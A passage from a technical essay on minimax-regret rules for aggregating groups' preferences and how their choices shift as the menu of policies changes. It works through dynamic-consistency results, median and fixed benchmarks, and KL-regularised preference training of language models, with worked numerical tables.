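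Relative improvement is harder to estimate when a group has little to gain, because it divides by the group's possible gain. Han and colleagues prove an error bound that is inversely proportional to the smallest of the groups' possible gains. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if that smallest gain is one tenth as large, the same bound requires about a hundred times as much data.

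The baseline also affects the result. Han and colleagues recommend a simple one and warn against a predictor that is already a compromise between the groups, because the remaining gap would no longer measure how much each group could gain. That advice is easy to follow in regression, where the baseline can predict the average. It is harder to follow when the baseline is an existing system, because such systems are usually compromises already.

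### The rules side by side

The table assumes two groups, a designer who can randomise, and fixed weights in the weighted sum. IIA again means choice consistency.

| Rule | Satisfies IIA | Who can't lose when the menu grows | Unaffected by a change in one group's units | Needs a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret (equal loss) | No | A group, if no other group's benchmark changes | No | No |
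| Kalai-Smorodinsky | No | A group, if no other group's benchmark changes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | Nobody | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian | Yes | Everyone, if the designer discards unequal gains | No | Yes |
| Relative egalitarianism | No | Everyone, if all best and worst options stay the same | Yes | No |
| Maximin | Yes | Everyone, if the designer discards unequal utility | No | No, but it needs comparable levels |
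| Weighted sum | Yes | Nobody | No | No |

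## Which policies should count toward the benchmark

Minimax regret fails IIA because it takes its benchmarks from the menu. If the benchmarks came from somewhere else, the rule would pass, and the proof is short. Let each group's benchmark be a fixed number $b_g$, and let $v_g(x) = u_g(x) - b_g$ be the group's utility measured from it. Then

$$\max_g \big(b_g - u_g(x)\big) = -\min_g v_g(x),$$

so minimising the largest regret is the same as applying maximin to the shifted utilities. Each policy now has a score, $\min_g v_g(x)$, which depends only on its own utilities and the fixed numbers. Adding or removing other policies doesn't change the score, so both forms of IIA hold, and pairwise choices can't cycle. Halpern and Leung prove their theorem about weighted regret in a similar way, on a single menu where every benchmark is 0.

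In the opening example, P has a lower maximum regret than Q when the benchmarks are set by P and Q alone, and Q has the lower one when R is included. If the designer keeps either pair of benchmarks, adding or removing R doesn't change the choice between P and Q, so the menu dependence comes entirely from recalculating the benchmarks.

The designer therefore needs to decide which policies set the benchmarks. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) distinguish the menu of policies the designer can still choose from the *reference menu*, which contains the policies against which regret is measured. Fixing the reference menu secures choice consistency but not Arrow's condition, because even then new information about R could still change B's benchmark. But it doesn't require utility levels to be comparable across groups.

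### Policies that are no longer available

Ordinary minimax regret counts every currently available policy toward the benchmark. Advocates can exploit this by proposing extreme policies. Benchmarks also change without any manipulation, because each decision rules out some alternatives.

Halpern and Leung's example is a student with an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. Playing is worth something on each day. If the exam is hard, two days of study bring a large reward and no study brings a penalty. These numbers satisfy the paper's conditions:

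| Plan | Utility if hard | Utility if easy | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Play both days | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

On the first day, she plans to play that day and study the next. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that plan from the reference menu, the benchmark for a hard exam falls from 10 to 4. The largest regret is then 3 for studying and 2 for playing, so she plays again. She ends up with the plan she originally ranked last, even though she has learned nothing new.

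If she keeps the lost plan in the reference menu, the second-day regrets are still 6 and 8, and she studies. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping lost plans in the menu always preserves choice consistency when no information arrives. The benchmarks stay fixed, so a plan that was best among all the original plans is still best among those that remain.

The same calculation applies to two groups, with A in place of the hard exam and B in place of the easy one. A developer first rejects the design that would give A 10, intending to adopt the compromise that gives each group 4. Once the rejected design is no longer available, A's benchmark drops, and the developer switches to the policy that gives A 2 and B 7. This is hard to defend to A, because the developer chose the compromise mainly because of how much A was giving up, and then treated that sacrifice as a reason to give A even less.

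A developer who foresees the switch could rule out the compromise as unachievable. The remaining options give the groups (10, 0) or (2, 7), with largest regrets of 7 and 8 respectively, so the developer picks the first. B then gets nothing, whereas it would have received a share under the compromise if the developer could keep to a plan.

Some philosophers and economists think it irrational to care about options that are gone. Halpern and Leung show that this view can make a designer who uses regret abandon an earlier plan. Suppose the designer has rejected one of three policies. Of the two that remain, one gives groups A and B (1, 2) and the other gives them (2.1, 1). If the rejected policy would have given them (3, 0), the best plan at the start was to end with (2.1, 1). If it would have given them (0, 3), the best plan was to end with (1, 2). A designer who ignores the rejected policy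 sees the same two options in both cases, so she must make the same choice in both and abandon the original plan in one.

Keeping every old policy protects the benchmarks from deletions, but it also makes additions permanent. If B's advocates got R onto the menu for a single day, B's benchmark would stay at 11 even if the designer later found R to be unlawful. Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, find that an individual who regrets paths not taken may become too conservative or try to make up for missed opportunities. For a group, making up for a missed opportunity may be fair, but it seems less fair the longer ago the opportunity was missed.

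The benchmark could give a policy less weight the longer it has been unavailable. In an earlier version of their paper, Halpern and Leung (2015) suggest multiplying the regret measured against each option by a weight, which might depend on how recently the option was lost. The student then keeps to her plan only while the weight on studying both days is above 3/8, and after that she plays. Reducing the weight over time therefore delays the reversal but doesn't prevent it, although a designer might accept a reversal that comes long after the original decision.

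### When new information arrives

A fixed reference menu is no longer enough if the student learns something between the two days. In Halpern and Leung's second example, the exam may also be short or long, and after the first day she finds out whether it is hard or easy. She has two beliefs. The first, with weight 1, is that the exam is certainly hard and short. The second, with weight 0.6, spreads the probability equally over the other three cases. She multiplies the expected regret under each belief by its weight and looks at the larger result. The regrets are:

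| Plan | Hard, short | Hard, long | Easy, short | Easy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play, then study | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Play both days | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When news arrives, she multiplies each belief's weight by the probability it gave to that news, then rescales so that the largest weight is 1. Her largest weighted regrets are:

| Plan | Before the news | After "hard" | After "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|
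| Play, then study | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Play both days | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

She plans to study, but she will play instead whichever announcement she hears. Before the announcement, she has to judge each plan by one belief at a time, and that belief covers both possible announcements. Afterwards, the worst belief can differ between announcements. For studying, the worst belief is the first one after "hard" and the second one after "easy".

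To prevent such reversals, Halpern and Leung require regret to be *separable*. For an announcement $E$ and its opposite $E^c$, the regret of a plan $f$ before the news must satisfy

$$\operatorname{reg}(f) = \max_{(\Pr,\,\alpha)} \alpha\Big(\Pr(E)\operatorname{reg}_{E}(f) + \Pr(E^c)\operatorname{reg}_{E^c}(f)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the belief $\Pr$, and $\operatorname{reg}_E$ is the regret after hearing $E$. (A further clause ensures that regret after each announcement makes some difference beforehand.) In the example, the right-hand side is 1.2 for studying and 0.72 for playing, but the actual regrets are 1.0 and 1.2.

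They prove that separability is equivalent to four axioms on choices. The most important is that if she would choose a plan after hearing $E$, and also after hearing the opposite, she would choose it before hearing either. Another is choice consistency. Together with a fixed reference menu, the axioms rule out reversals. A single probability distribution always satisfies them. A larger set of beliefs generally has to be *rectangular* to satisfy them. Roughly, this means that she can combine one belief's probability for the news with a second belief about what follows "hard" and a third about what follows "easy", and the result is still in the set.

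Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, studied the same conflict between anticipated regret and consistency over time. Halpern and Leung report his finding that if forgone options don't count, a consistent decision maker must have a single probability distribution at every stage after the first. Regret then no longer affects later choices.

These results apply only partly to groups. Learning that the exam is hard eliminates the easy cases, but learning more about users rarely eliminates a group. A developer could eliminate one by finding out which of two countries will license a system, and then the calculation applies with sets of possible population shares in place of beliefs. More often, the developer learns how much each policy is worth to each group, and all the groups remain.

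### Plans that survive the data

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* asks whether a person who commits to a minimax regret plan would still want to follow it after seeing the data. In its main example, a coin toss assigns each of $N$ people to a standard treatment or a new one. Let $N_0$ and $N_1$ be the numbers assigned to each, and $\bar y_0$ and $\bar y_1$ their success rates. A minimax regret plan adopts the new treatment when

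$$N_1\big(\bar y_1 - \tfrac12\big) - N_0\big(\bar y_0 - \tfrac12\big) > 0.$$

Suppose 1,000 people get the standard treatment and 55% succeed, while 100 get the new one and 99% succeed. The score is 49 − 50 = −1, so the plan keeps the standard treatment. Few people would defend that choice. The plan is designed for the situations with the largest expected regret, where the success rates differ by only about 0.023, but here they differ by 0.44. Fair coin tosses would almost never split people so unevenly, so handling this case badly adds almost nothing to the plan's expected regret, as calculated before treatments are assigned.

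Milder versions occur in real data. The paper reanalyses an experiment with 500 Saudi men, half of whom learned how many other men support women working outside the home. The outcome was whether they signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In 18 subgroups, the minimax regret plan withholds the information although a standard one-sided test favours providing it, at the 5% level in two subgroups and at the 10% level in the other 16. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. The subgroups overlap and come from a search through many combinations of traits, so they can't be used to estimate how common such conflicts are.

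The paper's alternative asks the decision maker to specify in advance, for each possible data set $z$, the set $Q_z$ of beliefs they would use after seeing it. This could be every belief consistent with a confidence interval. They then choose the plan $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\max_{\pi \in Q_z} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\max_{a} u(a,\theta) - u(\delta(z),\theta)\Big)\right],$$

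where $\theta$ is the unknown truth, $a$ ranges over the actions available after $z$, and $\mu$ is the decision maker's distribution over data sets. The part inside the square brackets is the largest expected regret after seeing $z$. Each data set has its own term, so minimising the average means minimising every term, and the plan is still optimal once the data arrive. With an ordinary symmetric confidence interval for the difference in success rates, this version adopts the new treatment in the example above.

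The paper's characterisation adds two axioms to Stoye's axioms for regret with a set of probabilities. The first requires IIA for choices whose payoffs depend only on the data. The second requires that the comparison of two plans that differ only after one data set not depend on what the plans prescribe after any other data set. Choices satisfy all these axioms exactly when they follow the formula, and such choices determine $\mu$ and every $Q_z$ uniquely.

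The second new axiom is less attractive for groups. Suppose the only data are a fair coin toss, which is uninformative, and the designer must then adopt either P or Q. A plan to use P after heads and Q after tails gives A an expected regret of 1.5 and B one of 1. Using P whatever the result gives B a regret of 2. Under minimax regret, the designer therefore prefers the first plan before the toss but prefers P after tails, because Q would give A a regret of 3. A consistent designer who applies minimax regret after the toss always uses P, so B always bears the loss. If the aim is to share losses between groups, it may be better to commit to the first plan and keep to it.

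### A list drawn up in advance

The designer could instead fix a reference list of policies before anyone makes a proposal. Later proposals then can't change the benchmarks, but the choice depends on who wrote the list. If the list includes R, the rule ranks Q above P from then on, even if R turns out to be impossible to build. Advocates still have the same reasons to push for extreme policies, but they have to do it while the designer is drafting the list.

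A fixed list also preserves accidental advantages. Suppose the first list gives benchmarks of 10 for A and 8 for B only because early developers happened to understand A's needs better. As systems improve, policies appear that exceed both benchmarks, and the rule then maximises the smallest gain over them. This is the egalitarian solution with the old benchmarks as the fallback point. If the designer can later divide 40 units of utility freely between the groups, the rule gives A 21 and B 19, so A keeps its advantage of 2 indefinitely.

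Revising the list only at announced intervals would limit the damage, because revisions could reverse earlier choices only on known dates and the designer could check the candidate policies first. The check matters more than the timing. One possible test, in the spirit of Yu's restricted utopia point, is to exclude any policy that leaves some group below a minimum. A minimum of 5 would exclude R, which gives A 1. It would not exclude a policy that gives A 5 and B 9.5, and adding that policy would be enough to make the rule choose Q over P.

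### Each group's own best

A more ambitious benchmark is the best result anyone could achieve for a group by considering only that group. It may be higher than any shared policy can reach, and it doesn't depend on which shared policies are available.

*Leave No One Undermined* uses a benchmark of this kind. A planner decides what fraction of people to treat but can use only a few coarse traits, perhaps because using the others would be illegal, unfair or expensive. The planner still measures regret for every finer subgroup, relative to a rule that treats the subgroup exactly when treatment helps it on average. The paper minimises the population average of regret raised to a power $\alpha$, rather than the largest regret. At $\alpha = 1$ this is equivalent to maximising average welfare, and larger powers give more weight to large regrets, as larger values of $p$ do in Yu's distances.

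The paper illustrates the method with a German mentoring programme for disadvantaged adolescents. Those of lower socioeconomic status gained from it, while those of higher status did worse, possibly because mentoring displaced more useful support from their families. The planner can't use status to decide who gets a mentor:

| Share treated | Regret, lower status | Regret, higher status | Average regret | Best when |
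|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | $\alpha = 1$ |
| 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 | $\alpha = 2$ |
| 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | $\alpha = 3$ |

On these figures, minimax regret would treat about 75%, which leaves each group about 0.17 short.

So far, limiting the benchmark to available policies has made no difference, because treating everybody and treating nobody are both available. The limited and unconstrained benchmarks differ if there are mentors for only half the adolescents. The best available policy for the lower-status group is then to fill every place. If that policy sets the group's benchmark, minimax regret treats only about 38% of adolescents and leaves places empty, because the shortage has lowered the group's benchmark and therefore its regret. If the benchmark is still full treatment, minimax regret fills every place. This is a good argument for the unconstrained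 benchmark, since the group needs mentoring just as much when there are fewer mentors.

The paper also applies the method, with $\alpha = 2$, to two large trials. The first covers 9,223 applicants to an American job-training programme, where the planner may use only education and previous earnings to decide whom to treat. For people in the highest bracket of both, one estimate of the average effect on earnings is $41, which implies treating everyone, and another is −$3,361, which implies treating no one. The squared-regret rule treats 63%. The second trial covers 18,304 stroke patients, and a hypothetical doctor may use only age to decide who gets aspirin. The estimated average effect favours aspirin at every age considered, but the rule treats between 25% and 75% of patients at most ages, and close to half of those aged 75 to 85.

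The stroke result shows how much this approach depends on estimates for small subgroups. If aspirin helped everyone slightly, random error would still make it look harmful for many kinds of patient, which would pull the recommended share towards one half. The method corrects for errors in the estimated sizes of the effects, but not in their signs. A doctor would want much stronger evidence that aspirin harms some of these patients before withholding it from half the group at random.

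A group's own best is even harder to determine for open-ended systems. Suppose someone claims that a system built purely for B could give it 20. No shared policy gives B more than 11, and perhaps nobody has tried to build the B-only system. With benchmarks of 10 for A and 20 for B, the largest regrets are 14 for P, 12 for Q and 9 for R, so the rule adopts R and leaves A with 1. It adopts R whenever B's claimed best exceeds 17. New policies can't change a true unconstrained benchmark, but estimates of it can vary widely, and B's advocates have an incentive to argue for high ones.

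### Measuring from the median

Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring shortfalls from the median, which is another defence against extreme proposals. Their proof that a benchmark can be manipulated assumes that one new policy can raise it by any amount. Adding one policy moves a median no further than the next value in the list.

With P, Q and R available, the median is 7 for A and 8 for B. Adding one policy can raise these medians to at most 8.5 and 9.5, so Q never falls more than 1.5 below the median for either group. One addition cannot lower A's median below 4, so R always falls at least 3 below the median for A. No single addition can therefore make the rule pick R, whereas under ordinary minimax regret, adding a policy that gives A −1 and B 21 was enough.

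But the median depends on how many policies of each kind are listed. If the designer lists R three times, the medians become 1 and 11, so R has no shortfall for either group and wins. Under ordinary minimax regret, listing a policy again has no effect, because the best utility stays the same. Using the median also removes INA's protection against dominated options. With only P and Q available, median regret selects P. If B's advocates propose a policy that gives A 6 and B 7, which is worse than Q for both groups, the medians become 7 and 7, and the rule switches to Q.

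The designer would therefore need a way to decide when two policies are different enough to count separately. Near-copies of a system are easy to produce, and policies that vary continuously have no natural count. Using the median also changes what the shortfall means. A group whose best policy is far above its median has no greater claim than one whose best is barely above it, so the benchmark can no longer be justified by the argument that each group deserves something close to the best it could have had.

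The median also stops protecting against extreme proposals when policies combine separate measures whose effects add up. Adding one measure doubles the number of combinations, and half of them include it. If the measure would change a group's utility by $c$, the group's median moves by $c/2$, however large $c$ is and whether or not the designer adopts the measure.

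## Whether menu dependence makes regret-based alignment unstable

So far, most menus have been short lists, and a group could change the choice by getting one more policy onto the list. Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually adjust an existing model instead, so their menu is every model they can reach that way. This makes some of the reversals much smaller, but not for a developer who picks among a few finished models.

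### The menu in preference training

For each prompt, a language model gives every possible response some probability, so a policy is a lottery over responses. Training starts from a *reference model*, $\pi_0$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer learns a *reward*, a number that predicts how much people will like a response, and then makes high-reward responses more likely. The learned reward is less reliable for responses unlike the ones people compared, so the developer also limits how far the new policy $\pi$ moves from the reference. The usual measure of that distance is the *KL divergence*,

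$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that the reference rarely gives.

One way to apply the limit is a fixed budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) maximises the learned reward subject to a divergence of at most $K$, and Brodkey and colleagues use the same kind of limit. The menu is then every policy within that distance of the reference. The classical method, which Halpern and colleagues describe, instead charges for distance. If we treat the charge as part of each group's utility, then

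$$u_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r_g$ is the group's reward and a smaller $\beta$ makes it cheaper to move.

With this utility, a group's benchmark has a simple formula. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, prove a version for responses written in several steps. For a single response, it is

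$$b_g=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{r_g(y)/\beta}\big].$$

To see why, let $\pi_g$ be the policy that multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r_g(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting it into the utility gives

$$u_g(\pi)=b_g-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_g).$$

The last term is zero only when $\pi=\pi_g$, so $\pi_g$ is the group's favourite policy and $b_g$ is what the group gets from that policy. The group's regret under any other policy is $\beta$ times that policy's divergence from $\pi_g$. Minimax regret therefore selects the policy whose largest divergence from any group's favourite is smallest.

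The benchmark depends on $\beta$, which the developer sets. Suppose the reference gives two responses equally often, and a group values one at 1 and the other at 0. At $\beta=1$, the group's favourite policy picks the better response 73% of the time. Its expected value is 0.73, and subtracting a penalty of 0.11 gives a benchmark of 0.62. At $\beta=0.1$, with the same group and responses, the favourite policy almost always picks the better response, and the benchmark is 0.93.

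### What one new response can do

While the reference model and $\beta$ stay fixed, B's advocates can't add anything to the menu, because it already includes every lottery over the responses that the reference sometimes gives. The menu changes when the developer trains a new reference model or blocks a type of response. Under a fixed budget, raising $K$ also changes it. So to change the outcome, advocates would have to influence the reference model, perhaps by getting more examples like R into its training data.

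To see how much that would achieve, suppose P, Q and R are three responses to one prompt. Suppose also that the old reference gives P and Q half the time each, while the new one gives R 1% of the time and P and Q 49.5% of the time each.

| $\beta$ | B's benchmark, old reference | B's benchmark, new reference | Probability of P, old reference | Probability of P, new reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
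| 1 | 7.43 | 7.73 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 7.66 | 8.76 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 7.93 | 10.54 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| No charge | 8 | 11 | 0.60 | 0 |

The last row is the earlier result for lotteries, in which R displaces P completely. When the penalty for distance is high, R hardly matters, because B's favourite policy would incur a large penalty for raising the chance of R from 1% to near certainty. As the penalty falls, the original reversal returns.

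The charge also doesn't stop a sufficiently extreme response. If the new reference gives a response with probability $q$, and that response is worth $\Delta$ more to a group than its old benchmark, the benchmark rises by

$$\beta\log\big(1-q+q\,e^{\Delta/\beta}\big).$$

For large $\Delta$ this is close to $\Delta-\beta\log(1/q)$, and the deduction $\beta\log(1/q)$ doesn't grow with $\Delta$. At $\beta=1$ and $q=0.01$ the deduction is about 4.6, so a response worth 20 more to B would raise B's benchmark by about 15.4. A developer worried about extreme proposals still needs a ceiling on rewards or some other rule about which responses count.

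### A bound on the change

When a developer raises the budget $K$ or adds a finished model to a list, the menu grows without changing what the old policies are worth. In these cases there is a limit on how bad the new choice can be.

Let $M$ be the old menu, with benchmarks $b_g$, and let $V$ be the largest regret under the policy $x$ that minimax regret picks from it. Suppose a larger menu has benchmarks $b'_g$, none of them more than $e$ above the old one, and the rule picks $x'$ from it. Then

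$$\max_g\big(b_g-u_g(x')\big)\;\le\;\max_g\big(b'_g-u_g(x')\big)\;\le\;\max_g\big(b'_g-u_g(x)\big)\;\le\;V+e.$$

The first step holds because a larger menu can't lower a benchmark. The second holds because $x$ is still available and the rule ranked $x'$ at least as high. The third holds because each benchmark rose by at most $e$. So the new choice's largest regret, measured against the old benchmarks, is at most $e$ above the old minimum.

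In the opening example, $V$ is 2 and adding R raises B's benchmark by 3, so the new choice could have a largest regret of up to 5 by the old benchmarks. The rule picks Q, whose largest regret by those benchmarks is 3. Replacing R with a policy that gives B slightly more than 9 still makes the rule pick Q, but $e$ is then only slightly more than 1. Q's regret of 3 is almost exactly $V+e$ in that case, so no smaller bound would always hold.

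This bound limits the largest regret, but A still goes from 10 to 7 because B's benchmark rose by a little over 1. The bound guarantees only that A won't end up more than $V+e$ below its old benchmark, and here A loses almost that much. The increases also add up over time. If ten successive updates each raise a benchmark by 0.5, the bound after the last is $V+5$.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, raise the same problem for American heart patients, whose menu of achievable outcomes changes with donor supply, the patient population and clinical practice. They point out that a regret bound for one feasible set "does not generally transfer to another". They measure regret across the possible utility functions of a single stakeholder whose preferences they haven't fully learned,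 but the point also holds for groups.

They address this by learning the utilities themselves, from about 40 comparisons per participant, and then optimising over whatever policies are available. The resulting policy achieves 95% of the utility that would have been possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current American policy. This result doesn't test regret between groups, because they average the stakeholders' utilities. But it suggests that a developer who does use regret could sensibly store each group's estimated utilities and recalculate the regrets whenever the menu changes, instead of relying on a guarantee calculated for an earlier menu.

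They also show how regret could give a guarantee that still holds when the menu changes, again by fixing the benchmarks in advance. If a person's regret is measured against every hypothetical outcome of a standard size, feasible or not, the benchmark is always 1. The largest regret is then half the squared distance between the estimated weights and the furthest weights that remain possible.

### Errors in the benchmarks

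A developer rarely knows the benchmarks exactly. Konti and colleagues' result for predictors applies here too, so if the benchmark errors differ between groups by at most $D$, the chosen policy's largest true regret is at most $D$ above the minimum.

When the developer charges for distance, we can also limit how far the policy itself moves. With the correct benchmarks, minimax regret picks a policy $\pi^*$ that also minimises a weighted average of the groups' regrets, for some weights. The formula for regret implies that any other policy $\pi$ raises that average by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The largest regret is never below the average, and at $\pi^*$ the two are equal, so it rises by at least as much. Since the errors can raise the largest regret by at most $D$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that the developer ends up with satisfies

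$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\le \frac{D}{\beta}.$$

Suppose that the reference gives only P and Q, $\beta$ is 1 and the developer overestimates B's benchmark by 0.3. In training, the error lowers the probability of P from 0.58 to 0.52. A developer choosing between P and Q as finished models would still choose P after the same error, because the choice switches to Q only when the estimate of B's benchmark passes 9. With a short list, small errors therefore have no effect and a slightly larger one reverses the choice, while in training the effect grows gradually with the error.

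Estimation errors can be large. The obvious way to estimate a benchmark is to sample responses from the reference model, average $e^{r_g/\beta}$ and apply the formula. If the reference model gives R 1% of the time, a sample of 50 responses contains no R about 60% of the time. When R is missing, the estimate of B's benchmark at $\beta=0.1$ is about 7.9 instead of 10.5. A low penalty for distance from the reference model therefore lets rare responses affect the choice more and makes their effect harder to measure.

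The learned reward can also be wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* starts from a 2023 empirical finding by Gao and colleagues that, as the budget $K$ grows, the true reward first rises roughly with the square root of $K$, then peaks and falls because the policy exploits mistakes in the learned reward. A benchmark calculated from the learned reward can't fall as $K$ grows, since the menu only gets larger. Past the peak, a group's measured claim can therefore keep growing while the policy used to justify it gets worse for the group. The value of $K$ at the peak depends on how many comparisons the developer has, so a group that supplied few of them may have an inflated benchmark.

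### Why learned rewards suit regret better than maximin

Comparisons reveal a group's rewards only up to an added constant. With a language model, each prompt has its own constant, because people compare responses to the same prompt.

These constants cancel out of regret, even after averaging over prompts, but maximin can pick different policies under two sets of rewards that fit the data equally well.

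This is a good argument against applying maximin to raw learned rewards, but it doesn't by itself favour regret, because a developer could instead subtract each group's average reward under the reference model and maximise the smallest gain. The constants cancel here too, and once the reference is fixed, the baseline doesn't depend on any other policy. This is the egalitarian solution with the reference model as the fallback. Its drawback is that it favours the reference model's existing behaviour. If the reference gives P and Q equally often, making P more likely hurts B and making Q more likely hurts A, so the rule changes nothing. Minimax regret would make P somewhat more likely, because A has more to gain.

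The earlier problem with units remains, since a group's learned rewards are larger if its members answer more consistently. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds that people often judge responses by what is easy to check, such as fluency or length. If people pay equal attention to every comparison, limited attention only rescales the reward. If their attention varies between comparisons, there may be no single reward that explains their choices, and the reward that training recovers depends partly on which comparisons the developer asked for. Two groups with the same preferences could then have different regrets because they judged different comparisons.

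In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) respond to the problem of units by avoiding rules that depend on them. They study people whose rewards we infer from behaviour, which leaves both the constant and the unit undetermined. Setting each person's worst possible policy to 0 and best to 1 would give a common scale, but they prefer to use only how each person ranks the policies. They measure this by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less than the chosen one. In their experiments, a rule designed to put the chosen policy high in everyone's ranking looked especially fair. But such a rule ignores how strong each preference is, and regret was attractive when one group had little at stake because it used that information.

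### Menu dependence in the standard method

Regret is not the only source of menu dependence in alignment. Standard RLHF has it too. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to blue, and three prefer blue to red, so a model trained on their comparisons learns to answer blue. Now add green. The first two people rank it between red and blue, and the other three rank it last:

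| Colour | Times people prefer it to red | To blue | To green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

If each pair is compared equally often, the learned reward ranks responses by these totals, a voting rule called the Borda count. The model now learns to answer red, even though nobody's view of red and blue has changed and the model never answers green.

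This reversal is arguably harder to defend than the one R causes under minimax regret. R matters because B could have had more under it, whereas green matters only because red beats it more often than blue does. The result therefore depends on which responses the developer happened to include in the comparisons. The near-copies discussed earlier can have a similar effect, although *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports that other researchers have reduced that problem by weighting comparisons differently in training.

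Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the learned reward with a *maximal lottery*, a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats in a majority vote. In the example, it always gives blue, whether or not green is available. But a majority vote doesn't measure how much people care, and its result can be very sensitive to group size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two groups that prefer different responses. If one group's share moves from just below half to just above it, both standard RLHF without a distance penalty and the maximal lottery switch from always giving one response to always giving the other. Minimax regret over lotteries doesn't jump here, because it doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. If the groups care equally, it gives each response half the time, even when one group is a hundred times larger.

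Some failures happen before any rule for combining groups is applied. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) discusses rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features. Even the best-fitting reward of this type can score a response above one that everybody prefers. Minimax regret never ranks a policy above one that every group likes better, but this helps only if the groups' learned rewards match what they like. A reward fitted to a group whose members disagree can have the same flaw.

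### What researchers have trained

Most work on serving several groups with one language model has used maximin. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a separate reward for each group and trains the model to maximise the lowest expected reward. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that this method works badly when the group with the lowest reward is also small. In a test with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before the method came close to treating the two groups equally.

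A small group provides too few comparisons to learn its reward accurately. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore learn a set of shared features from everyone's comparisons, and use each group's own data only to decide how much those features matter to that group. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this raised the win rate against a competitor's responses by up to 20%. Minimax regret would probably need a similar approach, since it relies on the same group rewards and on benchmarks calculated from them.

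*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy without a separate reward model and minimises the largest *preference loss* across groups. This loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices. It depends only on differences in reward, so the arbitrary constants cancel. But a group whose members often contradict each other has a high loss under any model. Excess-risk methods correct for this by subtracting the best attainable loss. The method of Ramesh and colleagues also includes the group's identity in the prompt, so a flexible enough model could give every group its favourite policy, which would remove the conflict between groups.

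Other papers combine groups' rewards in different ways. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compares total utility, maximin and the product of the groups' utilities. *Projection Optimization* (2025) comes closer to regret. In one version, each group has a target set of acceptable results, and training brings the model's expected rewards as close as possible to the results that all the groups accept. The targets are fixed in advance, so new policies don't change them. *APPA* (2026) trains one model from the preferences of separate groups and reports the average and the lowest of the groups' scores. We can't calculate any group's regret from the lowest score alone, because we would also need to know how well each group scores under a model trained only for it.

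Brodkey and colleagues compare each group with its own best policy within the KL budget, but they use a ratio rather than regret and let the model treat groups differently. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, the best fixed lottery was worth 1.08 times what the group received, compared with 1.28 times under a method that ignores groups. Widening the budget would raise each group's benchmark or leave it unchanged, so these ratios, like regrets, apply only to one menu.

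### Regret over uncertain rewards

The most developed use of minimax regret in RLHF is in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026). There, the columns of the table are different guesses about the true reward rather than user groups. The developer must choose one policy before learning which guess is right, so this is Savage's original problem with rewards in place of states.

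For one prompt, they consider every reward whose total difference from the learned reward is at most $\delta$. Suppose that three responses have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and $\delta$ is 2. We can compare three ways to choose a lottery over them:

| Approach | Probabilities | Lowest possible value | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the learned reward | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximise the lowest value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
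| Minimise the largest regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Maximising the lowest value spreads the probability evenly over the top two responses, because the worst error always reduces the reward of whichever response the policy uses most. Minimising regret also hedges but keeps more probability on the response that looks best. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, even with the wrong numbers, the policy that minimises regret has a true value at least as high as the policy that maximises the lowest value.

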